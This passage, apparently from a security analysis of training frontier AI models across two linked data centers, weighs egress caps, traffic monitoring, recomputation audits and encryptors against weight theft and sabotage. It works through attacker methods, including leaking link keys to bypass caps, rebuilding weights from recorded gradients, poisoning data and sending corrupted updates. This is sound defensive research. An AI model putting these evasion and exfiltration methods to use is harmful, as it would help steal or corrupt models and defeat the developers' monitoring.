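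The link can have its own cap, set just above the traffic the run needs. At full speed, a connection like WhiteFiber's could carry the trillion-weight model in a fraction of a second. Limited to 17 gigabits per second, it would take 16 minutes to carry the 16-bit weights and four minutes to carry a 4-bit copy. Four minutes might be enough for an automatic system to cut the connection, but not for a person to investigate first. A cap this tight would also make a failed site slower to recover.

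So the cap can't be the main defense on this link. In SC-7(10), the cap is supposed to work when monitoring fails, but here monitoring would have to work without the cap as a backup. The other site already holds a full copy of the model, so the danger is that the data reaches someone else. The developer therefore also has to control where the traffic can go and who can read it on the way.

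## Can synchronization traffic be separated from ordinary egress?

A strict cap on a site's other exits works only if synchronization traffic doesn't use them. The developer can give this traffic its own route. The developer can also try to recognize the traffic by its volume and timing or by its contents.

### A separate route

AI data centers generally have two networks. A back-end network connects the chips to each other, and a front-end network connects the servers to storage, users and the outside world. A synchronization link can extend the back-end network from one site to the other without going through the front-end network.

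The synchronization link needs its own fiber, network cards and switches, with fixed equipment at each end and no path to the internet. The NIST catalog that Thiergart and colleagues adapt lets organizations separate systems either physically or logically. Logically separated networks may share a switch and be kept apart only by its settings, so an intruder who takes over the switch can join them. If each network has its own switches, someone has to move a cable to join them.

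A training server is a weak point because it usually sits on both networks. It loads data over the front end and exchanges gradients over the back end, so an intruder on the server can copy data from one to the other. The cap therefore works only if it covers every front-end exit, including those for maintenance, and nobody can add another. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data center. They assume that someone physically monitors the building, since a hidden cable would bypass the device. A separate synchronization link depends on the same assumption.

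The developer can also make the fast link reject everything except model fragments of a known size, and send the learners' status reports to the syncer through the capped exit instead. In Decoupled DiLoCo with 24 fragments, for example, each report holds about 50 numbers, or roughly 400 bytes. One report every 10 seconds uses about 0.3 kilobits per second, well under a cap of 0.5 megabits per second.

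Data sent over a separate route can only go to the other site. If a thief at site A sends the weights over it, they arrive at site B, which already has them. The thief still has to get them out through one of the other exits, which are capped at both sites. But a thief inside both sites could take half of the trillion-weight model from each and finish in six months instead of a year. To keep the minimum at a year, the developer would have to halve each site's cap to 0.25 megabits per second.

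The route doesn't show what the data is or what site B does with it. If site B had even one uncapped exit, data from site A could leave through it, and the cap at A would be useless.

### Rate and timing

Synchronization follows a schedule, so a monitor can compare the traffic with what the run should be sending. The way the developer divides the model partly determines how regular the traffic is. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares several methods. Dividing the model by layers can leave some steps with nothing to send and others with a large block. Google instead sorted the model's tensors (its blocks of weights) by size and, starting with the largest, added each one to whichever of the 24 fragments was smallest at the time. One fragment is then sent at every step, and most are nearly equal in size. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, forms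 a much larger fragment of its own, but it is also sent at a known point in the cycle. For the trillion-weight model with 4-bit values, the expected traffic would average 21 GB every 10 seconds.

Failures disturb this pattern. If a learner recovers by copying about 6 TB of weights and optimizer state from the other site, the transfer looks just like a theft. A developer could run at least two learners at each site so that a failed learner can recover from another at the same site. The developer could also require a person to approve any recovery across the link.

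Monitoring works best if the link leaves no room for extra data. The sites could send one message of fixed size at each step, padded where necessary, and raise an alarm if any additional byte is sent. This would still not detect a thief who sent weights in place of an update, and losing that update might not noticeably harm the run, since DiLoCo tolerates lost updates well.

Two recent projects use traffic rates for a different purpose, to show outsiders that a data center is serving a model and not training one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They first estimated that training the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with 10-second steps would require each copy to send about 1.3 TB and receive the same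 amount every step, or roughly 260 GB per second in total. A group of 72 chips serving the same model would produce only about 1.4 MB of text per second.

Their experiment used two machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. They measured the traffic between the machines during training, during text, image and video generation, and during a DiLoCo run meant to evade the limit.

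| Activity | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, models of 8 and 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, $H = 500$ | almost none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | about 0.01 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each burst was still more than 100 times the limit, and the monitor caught it.

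Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in their prototype. The monitoring software runs on the machines it checks, so their operator could easily falsify its reports. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts, although a second alarm goes off when more than 2 GB cross in an hour. The tests used small models and did not cover reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model, both of which may need much less communication.

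The experiment also shows why rates can't separate synchronization from theft. Loading a model onto the chips, a normal part of serving users, exceeded the limit too. The monitor detects large transfers, and a copy of the weights is as large as a gradient exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in one direction, while training moves it in both. A check for equal traffic in the two directions could catch a copy sent in addition to the updates, but would miss one sent in place of an update.

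The other project, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, is a design by Lucid Computing, a company that develops ways to verify how AI chips are used. It divides a data center into pods of 72 chips and limits each pod to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That limit is about twice the traffic Lucid expects from the most demanding mix of legitimate requests. A router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to cooperate on training.

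Lucid considers a secret attempt to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for current frontier models. Training would need 480 to 960 TB of fast memory, and a pod has 13.5 TB, so one copy of the model would have to be spread over 36 to 71 pods. The pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly over their slow connections. Lucid estimates that the run would take at least 350 times as much chip time as normal, and more probably 1,000 to 10,000 times.

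Nobody has built this design or tested it against attackers, and an AI research tool produced the estimates. Raising the limit to 10 gigabits per second would cut the slowdown by a factor of ten. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold, so Lucid wants an auditor to reassign the pods at random.

The design also doesn't cover models small enough to train within one pod. At Lucid's lower figure of 8 bytes of memory per weight, the trillion-weight model would need 8 TB, so it would fit. With $H = 500$ and 4-bit values, its synchronization traffic would average 0.8 gigabits per second, below the limit. The random routing would still hinder such a run, but the traffic rate alone would no longer distinguish it from serving users.

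Both limits are too loose to prevent theft. At 1 megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out the trillion-weight model in 23 days. At 1 gigabit per second, they could copy it out of one of Lucid's pods in about four and a half hours, and 100 pods that each sent a different part could finish in under three minutes.

Rate monitoring is more useful on the exits that synchronization traffic doesn't use. Large transfers are normal on the synchronization link, but the other exits should never carry gigabytes per second, so a transfer at that rate is a clear sign that something is wrong.

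### What an inspector could see

Companies often scan outgoing traffic for documents, known file types or other recognizable patterns. An update is a long list of small positive and negative numbers with few such patterns. Comparing updates from different sites doesn't help much either, because they are nearly perpendicular outside the embedding layer, so one site's update is a poor predictor of another's.

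An inspector could check that each message has the right length and number format, but a compressed copy of the weights could have them too. The inspector could also look for updates of unusual size. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested similar signals in *ReplayAudit*, which studies how a customer can check whether a company fine-tuned a model by the agreed procedure. In six runs with a 7-billion-weight model, they tampered with five of 200 steps, then ranked the steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved. When they quadrupled the learning rate, the top 15% of the ranking contained three of the five altered steps in every run. When they skipped the update, it contained one altered step in one run and none in the other two. Simple statistics can therefore catch some kinds of tampering and miss others, and these tests did not include theft.

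Encryption makes inspection even harder. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips to encrypt outgoing data before the rest of the server can read it. A device at the edge of the site could then measure only the volume and timing of the traffic, because the contents would look like random bits.

The developer could give the inspection device the keys, but under data parallelism it would have to process 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers network taps for links of around 100 gigabytes per second and suggests that they record only random samples. Speed may therefore be a smaller problem than secrecy. If the sites shard the model or use a central syncer, the device would see the weights themselves. Otherwise it would see the changes to the weights, which a thief with an older copy could use to update it. The device would need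 the same protection as the training chips, and it would be an attractive target because all the synchronization traffic passes through it.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a device at the boundary that does not need to hold the encryption keys. It stores a hash of everything that passes, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It hashes encrypted traffic without decrypting it, and the data center's operator keeps the original data and the keys. An auditor can later ask for randomly chosen records and check whether they match the hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device also overwrites unused fields in packet headers and evens out the timing of packets, since either could carry information that a check of the contents would miss.

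This is only a design, and it covers traffic between a data center and its customers. Cankaya and colleagues leave the links between chips to later work. A hash proves only that the data shown to the auditor is the data that crossed the boundary. To check that the data is a genuine update, the auditor has to recompute it.

### Recomputing a sample of the updates

With the same weights, data, settings and random numbers, a training step should always produce the same update. A second set of machines can therefore repeat the step and compare its result with what the site sent. If every bit matches, the message contained only the update.

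Researchers first developed this kind of check for other purposes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed it for enforcing rules on large training runs, with the company saving checkpoints as it trains and an inspector rerunning some of the segments between them. The proposal built on a scheme called proof of learning, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. Rival countries using such a check would also need a data center they all trusted with their secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order". A developer checking its own link doesn't need a shared data center, because it can rerun the steps inside its own enclave.

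Decoupled DiLoCo already has part of what such a check needs. Its results depend on which learners report in time for each merge, so two runs would normally differ. To make a run repeatable, Google's system keeps an "event tape", which records the order of messages between the machines, the number of tokens each learner has processed, and every failure and recovery. In a replay, the machines follow the tape instead of the actual timing and reproduce the original result to the last bit. Google uses the tape to study the algorithm without interference from hardware and writes artificial tapes to simulate failures. Google does not present replay as a security measure.

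A security check on the synchronization link could combine the tape with hashes:

1. A tap on the link hashes every outgoing message. The training machines also save their state before each step and give an audit system the hashes of that state and of the tape.
2. Once the hashes are fixed, the audit system chooses some steps at random. The training machines can't know in advance which steps it will choose.
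3. The audit system loads the saved state for a chosen step, repeats the step with the same data and computes the message that the site should have sent.
4. It encrypts this message with the key that the site used, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it raises an alarm.

The audit system has to be separate from the training machines, so that an intruder in one doesn't control the other. It holds the full model, but it only needs to send out whether each step passed.

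The check requires arithmetic that can be reproduced exactly. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips often change the order to save time. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues used slower settings that fix the order, and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. At 7 billion weights, the full recording system increased training time by 13 to 50%, nearly all because of the slower settings. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software. These runs trained only a small set of added weights, so saving and restoring the full state of a frontier model would be much more demanding.

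In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for matching hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on a cluster, using operations that give identical results on different kinds of processors. Anyone can repeat a single step of the run on one ordinary machine. Gensyn's purpose was to prove which data and methods had produced the model. The fixed order of operations again slows training somewhat.

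An alternative that takes less computation is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) measured how much gradients vary between honest runs on different chips and rejected anything outside that range. Its random checks added 14.3% to the total computation. They caught every attack in the tests, but those attacks aimed to save work or change the model's behavior. Tolerating small differences is a weakness against theft, because differences too small to affect the model could still carry information.

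The closest test of recomputation as a defense against weight theft involved a model's answers to users. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used a separate server to check whether the model would plausibly have chosen each word in an answer. For a model with 30 billion weights, this limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

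Training differs from this case in two ways. Checking an answer is faster than writing it, because the server can process all the words at once, whereas repeating a training step takes as much computation as the original. However, a fully repeatable training step has only one correct result, while a model can give many acceptable answers to the same question, so an exact check of training would leave no room for hidden data in the numbers themselves.

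### What recomputation would cost

Suppose a thief sends a 4-bit copy of the trillion-weight model, which is 0.5 TB, in place of genuine updates over $m$ steps. If the audit system repeats each step independently with probability $p$, the chance that it catches at least one of the thief's steps is $1-(1-p)^m$.

| Method | Sent per step | Steps the thief needs | Detected if 1% of steps are repeated | Detected if 10% are repeated |
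|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16 bits | 2 TB | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 24 fragments, 16 bits | 83 GB | 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 24 fragments, 4 bits | 21 GB | 24 | 21% | 92% |

Random checks are weak under data parallelism because the whole model fits into one step's traffic. They work much better when each message is small. A thief who used only part of each message would need more steps, raising the chance of detection.

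Repeating 10% of the steps takes about 10% of the run's computation, but only if the state before each chosen step is available. For the trillion-weight model, the state is at least 6 TB, and the site would have to save it every 10 seconds and keep it until the audit system had chosen which steps to repeat. If the site saved its state only every 24 steps, the audit system would have to work forward from the last saved state to each chosen step, repeating about two-thirds of the run on average. Xia and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when their auditor repeated 34 steps to check eight.

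If exact arithmetic slowed the trillion-weight run by 13 to 50%, as in the 7-billion-weight tests, repeating 10% of the steps would bring the total extra computation to between 24 and 65%. Most of the upper figure comes from the slower arithmetic. Google doesn't report how much exact replay slows Decoupled DiLoCo, so the slowdown on its chips could be smaller. Checking every step would catch even a one-step theft but would double the computation. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking decentralized training with less computation, gives the example of a 320-worker run in which full duplication would leave only 160 workers for training.

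Nobody appears to have tested recomputing synchronization traffic as a defense against weight theft. The parts of such a defense exist separately, but the largest exact replays described here involved models about a seventieth the size of the trillion-weight model.

Recomputation also detects a theft only after the data has crossed the link. Checking every message before releasing it would delay the run, and Decoupled DiLoCo allows only two steps, or 20 seconds, for a whole exchange. The separate route gives the developer more time, because if the link leads only to site B and the caps on B's other exits hold, the stolen copy is still inside B when the audit detects the theft.

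## How much does a link between sites weaken a single secure enclave?

A dedicated synchronization link is safe only if nobody can read its traffic in transit and the weights are as hard to steal from site B as from site A. A developer who keeps the whole training run in one building avoids both risks.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two networks, one inside the other. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the outside world, but it may cover several data centers and remote offices joined by encrypted links. The weight enclaves sit inside it, and the ban on direct connections, which may make training across distant sites infeasible, applies only to them.

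The rule is a precaution, because Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance links can be "adequately secured against nation-state adversaries", even with several approved encryptors in a row. They list this among their open questions, ask for analysis of such links, and say new evidence may change the requirement. An unofficial copy of the June 4, 2026 revision keeps the same rule in *Security Architecture Overview* and the same question in *Open Questions*.

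The outer network's links may carry research code and other secrets that the draft is also meant to protect from states. The draft evidently allows two encryptors to protect those secrets, but not yet the weights.

### The second site and the link

Some of the added risk comes from having a second site at all. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a small chance $p_A$ of stealing the model from site A, $p_B$ of stealing it from site B, and $p_L$ of getting it from the link. The total risk is then roughly

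$$p_A \;\text{(one site)}, \qquad p_A + p_B \;\text{(two separate sites)}, \qquad p_A + p_B + p_L \;\text{(two linked sites)}$$

Adding the link exposes a developer only to $p_L$ if it already keeps a copy at B, for instance to run the model for users, but a developer that builds B in order to train there takes on both $p_B$ and $p_L$.

The link can also raise $p_A$ and $p_B$ themselves, because it gives an intruder at one site a path to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by a US think tank, warns that an intruder who takes over the management plane (the systems that start jobs, update firmware and control servers remotely) can spread through a whole cluster. If both sites share a management plane, breaking into either site is enough to reach both. The developer can instead give each site its own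 management network and allow only model updates across the link.

### Tapping the fiber

Someone with access to a fiber can copy the light passing through it. On a campus, the developer can guard the whole route. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require a protected distribution system (hardened conduit with alarms) for all enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area of a building, even when the traffic is encrypted. Government rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

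That control explicitly covers connections between buildings, so a developer might argue that a guarded campus counts as one facility. Meta's concrete-encased trench at Prometheus already resembles hardened conduit. Thiergart and colleagues don't settle whether a campus qualifies, but a link of a few kilometers would fit their scheme much more easily than one between states.

A developer can't easily put alarms on 1,000 km of leased fiber. A route that long needs an amplifier about every 80 km, so it has about a dozen small buildings where someone could install a tap, and another company's staff often hold the keys. For a long link, the developer has to rely on encryption and assume that a state can record everything sent over the fiber.

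An attacker who taps well-encrypted traffic can still see how much data is moving and when. Some encryptors can hide this by sending a steady stream, even when there is nothing to send. An attacker can also cut the cable. This stops a run that uses data parallelism, but sites using DiLoCo can keep training separately for a while.

### Two encryptors in a row

An **inline network encryptor** is a dedicated device that encrypts everything crossing a link between facilities. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two in series at each end, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the other. They take the idea from a US National Security Agency (NSA) program, where it is known as the "Rule of Two".

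The second device adds less protection if both could fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both devices fail is 0.01%. But if they also have a 0.1% chance of sharing a flaw, perhaps in a chip or code that both makers bought from the same supplier, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

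Two encryptors sold under different brands may come from the same manufacturer. NIST's *Certificate #4869* covers a family of encryptors made by the Australian company Senetas and distributed by Thales, and some of the listed models carry both names. A developer who bought one encryptor from each company could get the same hardware and firmware in both. The SL5 draft rules this out by defining different suppliers as different companies producing the devices.

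The draft also requires certification to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Level 2 devices must show signs of tampering, while Level 3 devices must also respond to it, for instance by erasing their keys when someone opens the case. The Senetas family is certified to Level 3, but the certificate marks "non-invasive security" as not applicable. That category covers attacks that leave the device intact, such as working out its keys from its power use. Certification is therefore weak evidence of protection against the attackers who matter most here.

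The NSA certifies a stricter class of device, called Type 1, for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues note that only the government and its contractors have access to Type 1 devices, and that these devices may be preferable if the government cooperates. The draft also leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against states.

The encryption settings also matter. The Senetas devices support three modes of AES encryption, and only one of them, GCM, also detects changes to the data. In CTR mode, an attacker can flip a bit of the decrypted message by flipping the same bit of the encrypted stream, without the key. In Reddy's simulations, a training run was ruined when one in a million of the bits that set the scale of an update had errors, so an attacker might sabotage training without reading any of the data. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption that both hides the data and detects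 changes.

### Keys are small

Under a cap of 0.5 megabits per second, an attacker would need a year to steal the trillion-weight model but only half a millisecond to send a 256-bit encryption key out of the site.

This gives a thief a way around the cap. An intruder inside site A leaks the link's keys through an ordinary exit, hidden among logs or test results, while a partner outside taps the fiber. The training run then delivers the data to the partner at full speed. With two encryptors in series, the intruder needs two keys, which take a millisecond to leak. If each of 50,000 chips also had its own key, the keys would total 1.6 MB and take about 26 seconds to leak. If the keys changed every hour, the intruder would have to keep leaking them, but at less than 4 kilobits per second.

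An enclave without a link isn't exposed to this attack, since no fiber outside it carries the bulk data. With a link, the cap on the other exits protects the weights only while the keys stay in hardware that the rest of the system can't read. Thiergart and colleagues require such storage inside the AI chips and want two authorized people to approve operations on keys that protect the models.

A thief could also record the traffic now and decrypt it later. The certificate for the Senetas devices lists elliptic-curve and RSA methods for exchanging keys, and a large quantum computer could break both. Thales' *Network Encryptor Family* (2022) describes a line of encryptors that also uses post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such a computer. Operators could also load the keys in advance instead of exchanging them over the link. An attacker who has to wait ten years to decrypt a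 frontier model may not gain much, because the model will be long out of date.

### Are encryptors fast enough?

The devices with the strongest certification are slow compared with the links between AI data centers. The table gives the top speed of one unit in one direction.

| Device | Speed | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Senetas and Thales | 100 Gbps | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 |
| Viasat KG-142 | 100 Gbps | NSA Type 1 |
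| General Dynamics TACLANE, two 400 Gbps modules | 800 Gbps | built to an NSA specification |
| Ciena optical modem | 800 Gbps per line | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 |
| PacketLight transponder | 1,600 Gbps | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 |

Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* advertises 200 gigabits per second, which is the total for both directions. Two published figures for the TACLANE differ for the same reason. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) promised 1.6 terabits per second in total, while the company's *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* now gives 800 gigabits per second each way. The NSA contract called for a "certifiable" device, and the company's product page doesn't list the 400-gigabit module as NSA-certified.

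Optical equipment is faster because it encrypts the signal as it enters the fiber, but neither product in the table reaches Level 3. PacketLight Networks (2025) announced Level 2 certification for its transponder in September 2025. The Ciena modem can encrypt up to 6.4 terabits per second over several lines, according to NIST's *Certificate #4913*. The certificate expires on December 8, 2026 unless NIST extends it.

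For the trillion-weight model, the number of 100-gigabit encryptors depends on the training method. The totals below include two encryptors in series at each site but no spares.

| Traffic | Rate, each way | In series, per site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, spread over the whole step | 1,600 Gbps | 2 × 16 | 64 |
| Data parallelism, finished in half a second | 32,000 Gbps | 2 × 320 | 1,280 |
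| 24 fragments, 4 bits, every 240 s | 17 Gbps | 2 × 1 | 4 |

The TACLANE would cut one layer from 16 devices to two, but the other layer has to come from a different maker. If that maker were Viasat, the other layer would still need 16 devices.

Even 1,280 encryptors are few compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a large run, so speed alone doesn't rule out an encrypted link for data parallelism. The larger problem is keeping them all working. An encryptor that "fails closed" stops all traffic when something goes wrong, which is safe but holds up training. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups for such devices.

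Encryption itself can be much faster. Meta encrypts links between regions with a capacity of at least 16,000 terabits per second, or 10,000 times the average traffic of the trillion-weight model. Meta hasn't said what certification that equipment has. A developer who wants Level 3 or Type 1 devices has to accept lower speeds, use many devices in parallel, or reduce the traffic.

### What a reader of the traffic would have

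If an attacker does get through the encryption, what they gain depends on how the sites train.

| Method | What crosses the link | What someone reading both directions has |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded model | Weights and gradients | The whole model after one step |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, syncer at one site | Weights | The whole model after 24 steps |
| Data parallelism | Gradients | The whole model, given the starting weights or a long recording |
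| DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo | Outer gradients | The whole model, given the starting weights |
| Model split by layers | Activations and their gradients | No weights, but material for training an imitation |

Sharding is the worst case, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the run's history.

Under plain data parallelism, the attacker sees only gradients. In a ring all-reduce between two sites, each site sends the finished gradient sum for half of the weights, so an attacker who reads both directions has the complete gradient of every step. They can feed it to their own copy of the optimizer to compute each weight update. If they also have the starting weights, perhaps from a stolen checkpoint, their weights will match the developer's apart from rounding errors.

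They may not need the starting weights at all. AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. One step has the form

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - u_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay and $u_t$ depends only on the gradients, which the attacker has. Suppose the attacker starts from a wrong guess. The true weights and the guess both shrink by the same factor and receive the same change, so the error shrinks too:

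$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_t$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate that averages 0.0001, the error falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 100,000 steps, or 11.6 days at 10 seconds a step. Recording the last 50 days of a run would leave an attacker with about 1.3% of the original error, and recording the last 100 days would leave 0.02%. Developers often exempt some layers from weight decay, and errors there would remain. The attacker also needs to know the optimizer's settings. Even so, sending gradients instead of weights isn't safe over a long run.

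DiLoCo's outer gradients already include the effect of the decay. An attacker who applies the outer optimizer to the recorded gradients and adds up the resulting updates can calculate exactly how much the shared weights have changed since the recording began. Any error in the attacker's copy of the starting weights carries over to the final weights, because nothing in this calculation shrinks it. Without the starting weights, the attacker would have only the difference between them and the final weights, which is probably useless unless the attacker can do a good deal of training to repair it.

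It therefore helps to keep the starting weights off the link. Each site can generate them from a shared random seed, which must stay secret and is short enough to carry by hand. This protection would be lost if a site that had dropped out received the current weights over the link even once, because the attacker could copy them and apply all later changes. An old checkpoint would also be enough if the attacker had recorded every exchange since it was saved. The Foundation for American Innovation calls checkpoints portable copies of the model and recommends strict access controls wherever developers store them.

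When the model is split by layers, the link carries no weights. An attacker who reads the traffic sees the inputs to site B's layers and the corrections that come back, and could try to train similar layers on these examples. That would take far more computing power than copying a file and would produce only an approximation of the layers.

Encrypting data between the chips leaves fewer places where anyone could read it. Inline encryptors protect traffic only outside the building, so the data is unencrypted between the servers and the encryptor. If the AI chips do their own encryption, as the draft requires, and block the server from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, an intruder who controls a server or a switch sees only encrypted data.

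If only the chips can decrypt an update, no device at the perimeter can inspect it. This conflicts with an older practice in network defense. ATO Pathways, a site that lists security requirements, includes a rule that encrypted traffic from another enclave must be decrypted and inspected at the perimeter before it enters.

### The other site's people and chips

Site B needs the weights unencrypted to train with them, so an attacker inside it doesn't have to break any encryption. Under data parallelism and DiLoCo, site B holds the complete model, so the weights are only as safe as the less secure site.

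Protecting B as well as A means repeating nearly all of the security measures. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded rooms, double-door entrances and alarms that bring guards within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without it needs an escort, so a second site needs a second team with that clearance. Staffing is one of the least certain parts of the plan, because Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

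Current practice is far from this standard. Prometheus and WhiteFiber's cluster both use other companies' buildings, which brings in outside staff whom the developer may not be able to vet.

Attestation lets one site check the other's chips before sending them anything. Each chip measures its software as it starts up and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. A chip at the other site can then confirm that the hardware is genuine and running approved firmware. This would stop an intruder from connecting an unauthorized machine or loading altered firmware.

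It wouldn't stop someone with physical access from attacking the chip itself, because chips have to compute on unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial security designs for AI chips exclude physical attacks. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and software checks also depend on a secure area of the server's main processor, whereas under the draft, the AI chip would control both. An intruder might also combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, to copy data out. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether chips that meet all its requirements will be ready in time.

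### Corrupted updates

Theft from site B does the developer the same harm whether or not B is linked to A, but the link lets an intruder at B sabotage the model at A.

Encryption that detects changes keeps outsiders from altering updates on the fiber. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls B's training machines from sending altered updates, because B encrypts and signs whatever those machines produce.

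Under data parallelism, B can send any gradient, and A will average it with its own. In a two-site ring, B also does the final addition for half of the weights, so it could ignore A's contribution there and send back any number. Adam limits the damage within a single step because it scales each change by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so even an enormous false value moves a weight by at most a few times the learning rate. An intruder who wants to plant a hidden behavior therefore has to keep sending false values for many steps, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

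DiLoCo's outer optimizer has no such scaling. With two sites and the settings from the first DiLoCo tests, a false outer gradient $v$ from B moves the shared weights by

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.7 \times (1 + 0.9)\,v \approx 0.67\,v$$

at the first exchange. Because of the outer momentum, the same false update keeps pushing in later rounds, and the total approaches $3.5\,v$ if A's training doesn't pull the weights back. One exchange can therefore do much more than one data-parallel step. A limit on the size of updates would help, provided that the intruder isn't content with small changes over many rounds.

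In Decoupled DiLoCo, a compromised learner could also exaggerate its token count to get more weight in the merge. It could gain further influence by delaying the other learners, since the syncer can go ahead with only one. Google designed these features to handle random hardware failures, not deliberate attacks. The syncer could check each token count against the site's number of chips and the time since its last report.

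With many sites, the developer could take the median of the updates or drop the outliers. Two sites provide no majority to check an update against, and comparing their updates wouldn't reveal much because even genuine updates from different sites point in very different directions. Recomputing a sample of B's steps would expose an invented update.

Recomputation would miss an attack through the training data. If an intruder slips poisoned text into B's share of the batch, B computes a correct gradient from it, and recomputing from the same text gives the same result. Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned data as malicious code and want to hold everything from outside in a separate area until it has passed screening. They also say the best available detectors don't work well enough against skilled attackers. Screening at A doesn't help if B screens its own data, so a developer would do better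 to screen all the data once and give both sites a fixed, hashed list of what to train on.

### One enclave or two?

Engineers who want to train across sites can argue that two equally protected sites are one enclave with a long cable in the middle. Governments already join sites this way. NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program, from which the SL5 draft takes its two-supplier rule, has a design called Multi-Site Connectivity. It uses two independent layers of commercial encryption to connect sites that handle information at the same classification level over networks they don't control. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists version 1.3.0, dated March 27, 2026, so the design is current. A developer might argue that if two layers are good enough for classified information, they are good enough for weights.

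The precedent is strong evidence that the cable can be secured, but weaker evidence that the rest of the system can be. Government sites that use the design have cleared staff and official oversight, which a private developer can only imitate. The design protects information in transit between trusted sites. It wasn't meant for two sites that continuously rewrite each other's model weights, their most valuable asset, and it doesn't restore the egress limit that the link removes.

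A closer example comes from three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which trained a shared language model without pooling their data. Carlson (2026) explains in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the labs' data sets contain useful knowledge but are hard to share. According to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025), a memorandum between the labs set common rules for managing data and transferring weights. This shows that separate high-security institutions can agree on procedures for this kind of training. But the labs had agreed to share the weights with each other, and their example does not show that a link between sites can protect the weights from theft by a state.

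The argument for separate enclaves is that they limit the damage when a defense fails. A flaw in the encryptors on a synchronization link may give an attacker the model, while the same flaw between two ordinary offices exposes only what the offices happened to send. Separate enclaves keep their egress limits, and an intruder who corrupts training at one can't change the weights at the other. It is reasonable to plan for the failure of any one defense when the opponent has a billion dollars and several years.

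Under the standard, a developer who can't get enough power at one site has to train a smaller model, wait, or find a training method that works with couriers. Some would probably ignore the standard instead. If they linked ordinary data centers with no special protection, the weights would be less secure than under a rule that allowed well-defended links.

Tests could narrow the disagreement. MATS, a research training program, reports that the SL5 team is building mock data centers with leading AI companies. Linking two of these and having experts attack them would produce some of the evidence requested in the draft.

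No one has yet published breach rates for any part of such a system, so nobody can say whether a link raises the risk of theft by 1% or doubles it. Some comparisons are still possible without those rates. Adding a link between two sites that already hold the model can't make theft harder, because every existing way to steal it would remain. A guarded cable on a campus exposes less than a leased one across several states. Sending changes to the weights exposes less than sending the weights themselves, and two encryptors from different makers protect the link at least as well as one.

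Comparing the link's risk with the second site's is harder. If both encryptors are sound and the keys never leave the hardware, site B's staff and chips are probably the greater danger, since anyone who gets past them finds the whole model unencrypted. For a developer worried mainly about criminals, the link would then add little to the risk of having site B. But a state that has secretly broken both encryptors could take the model without entering either building, and outsiders cannot estimate how likely that is.

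## Do low-communication methods make the weights safer?

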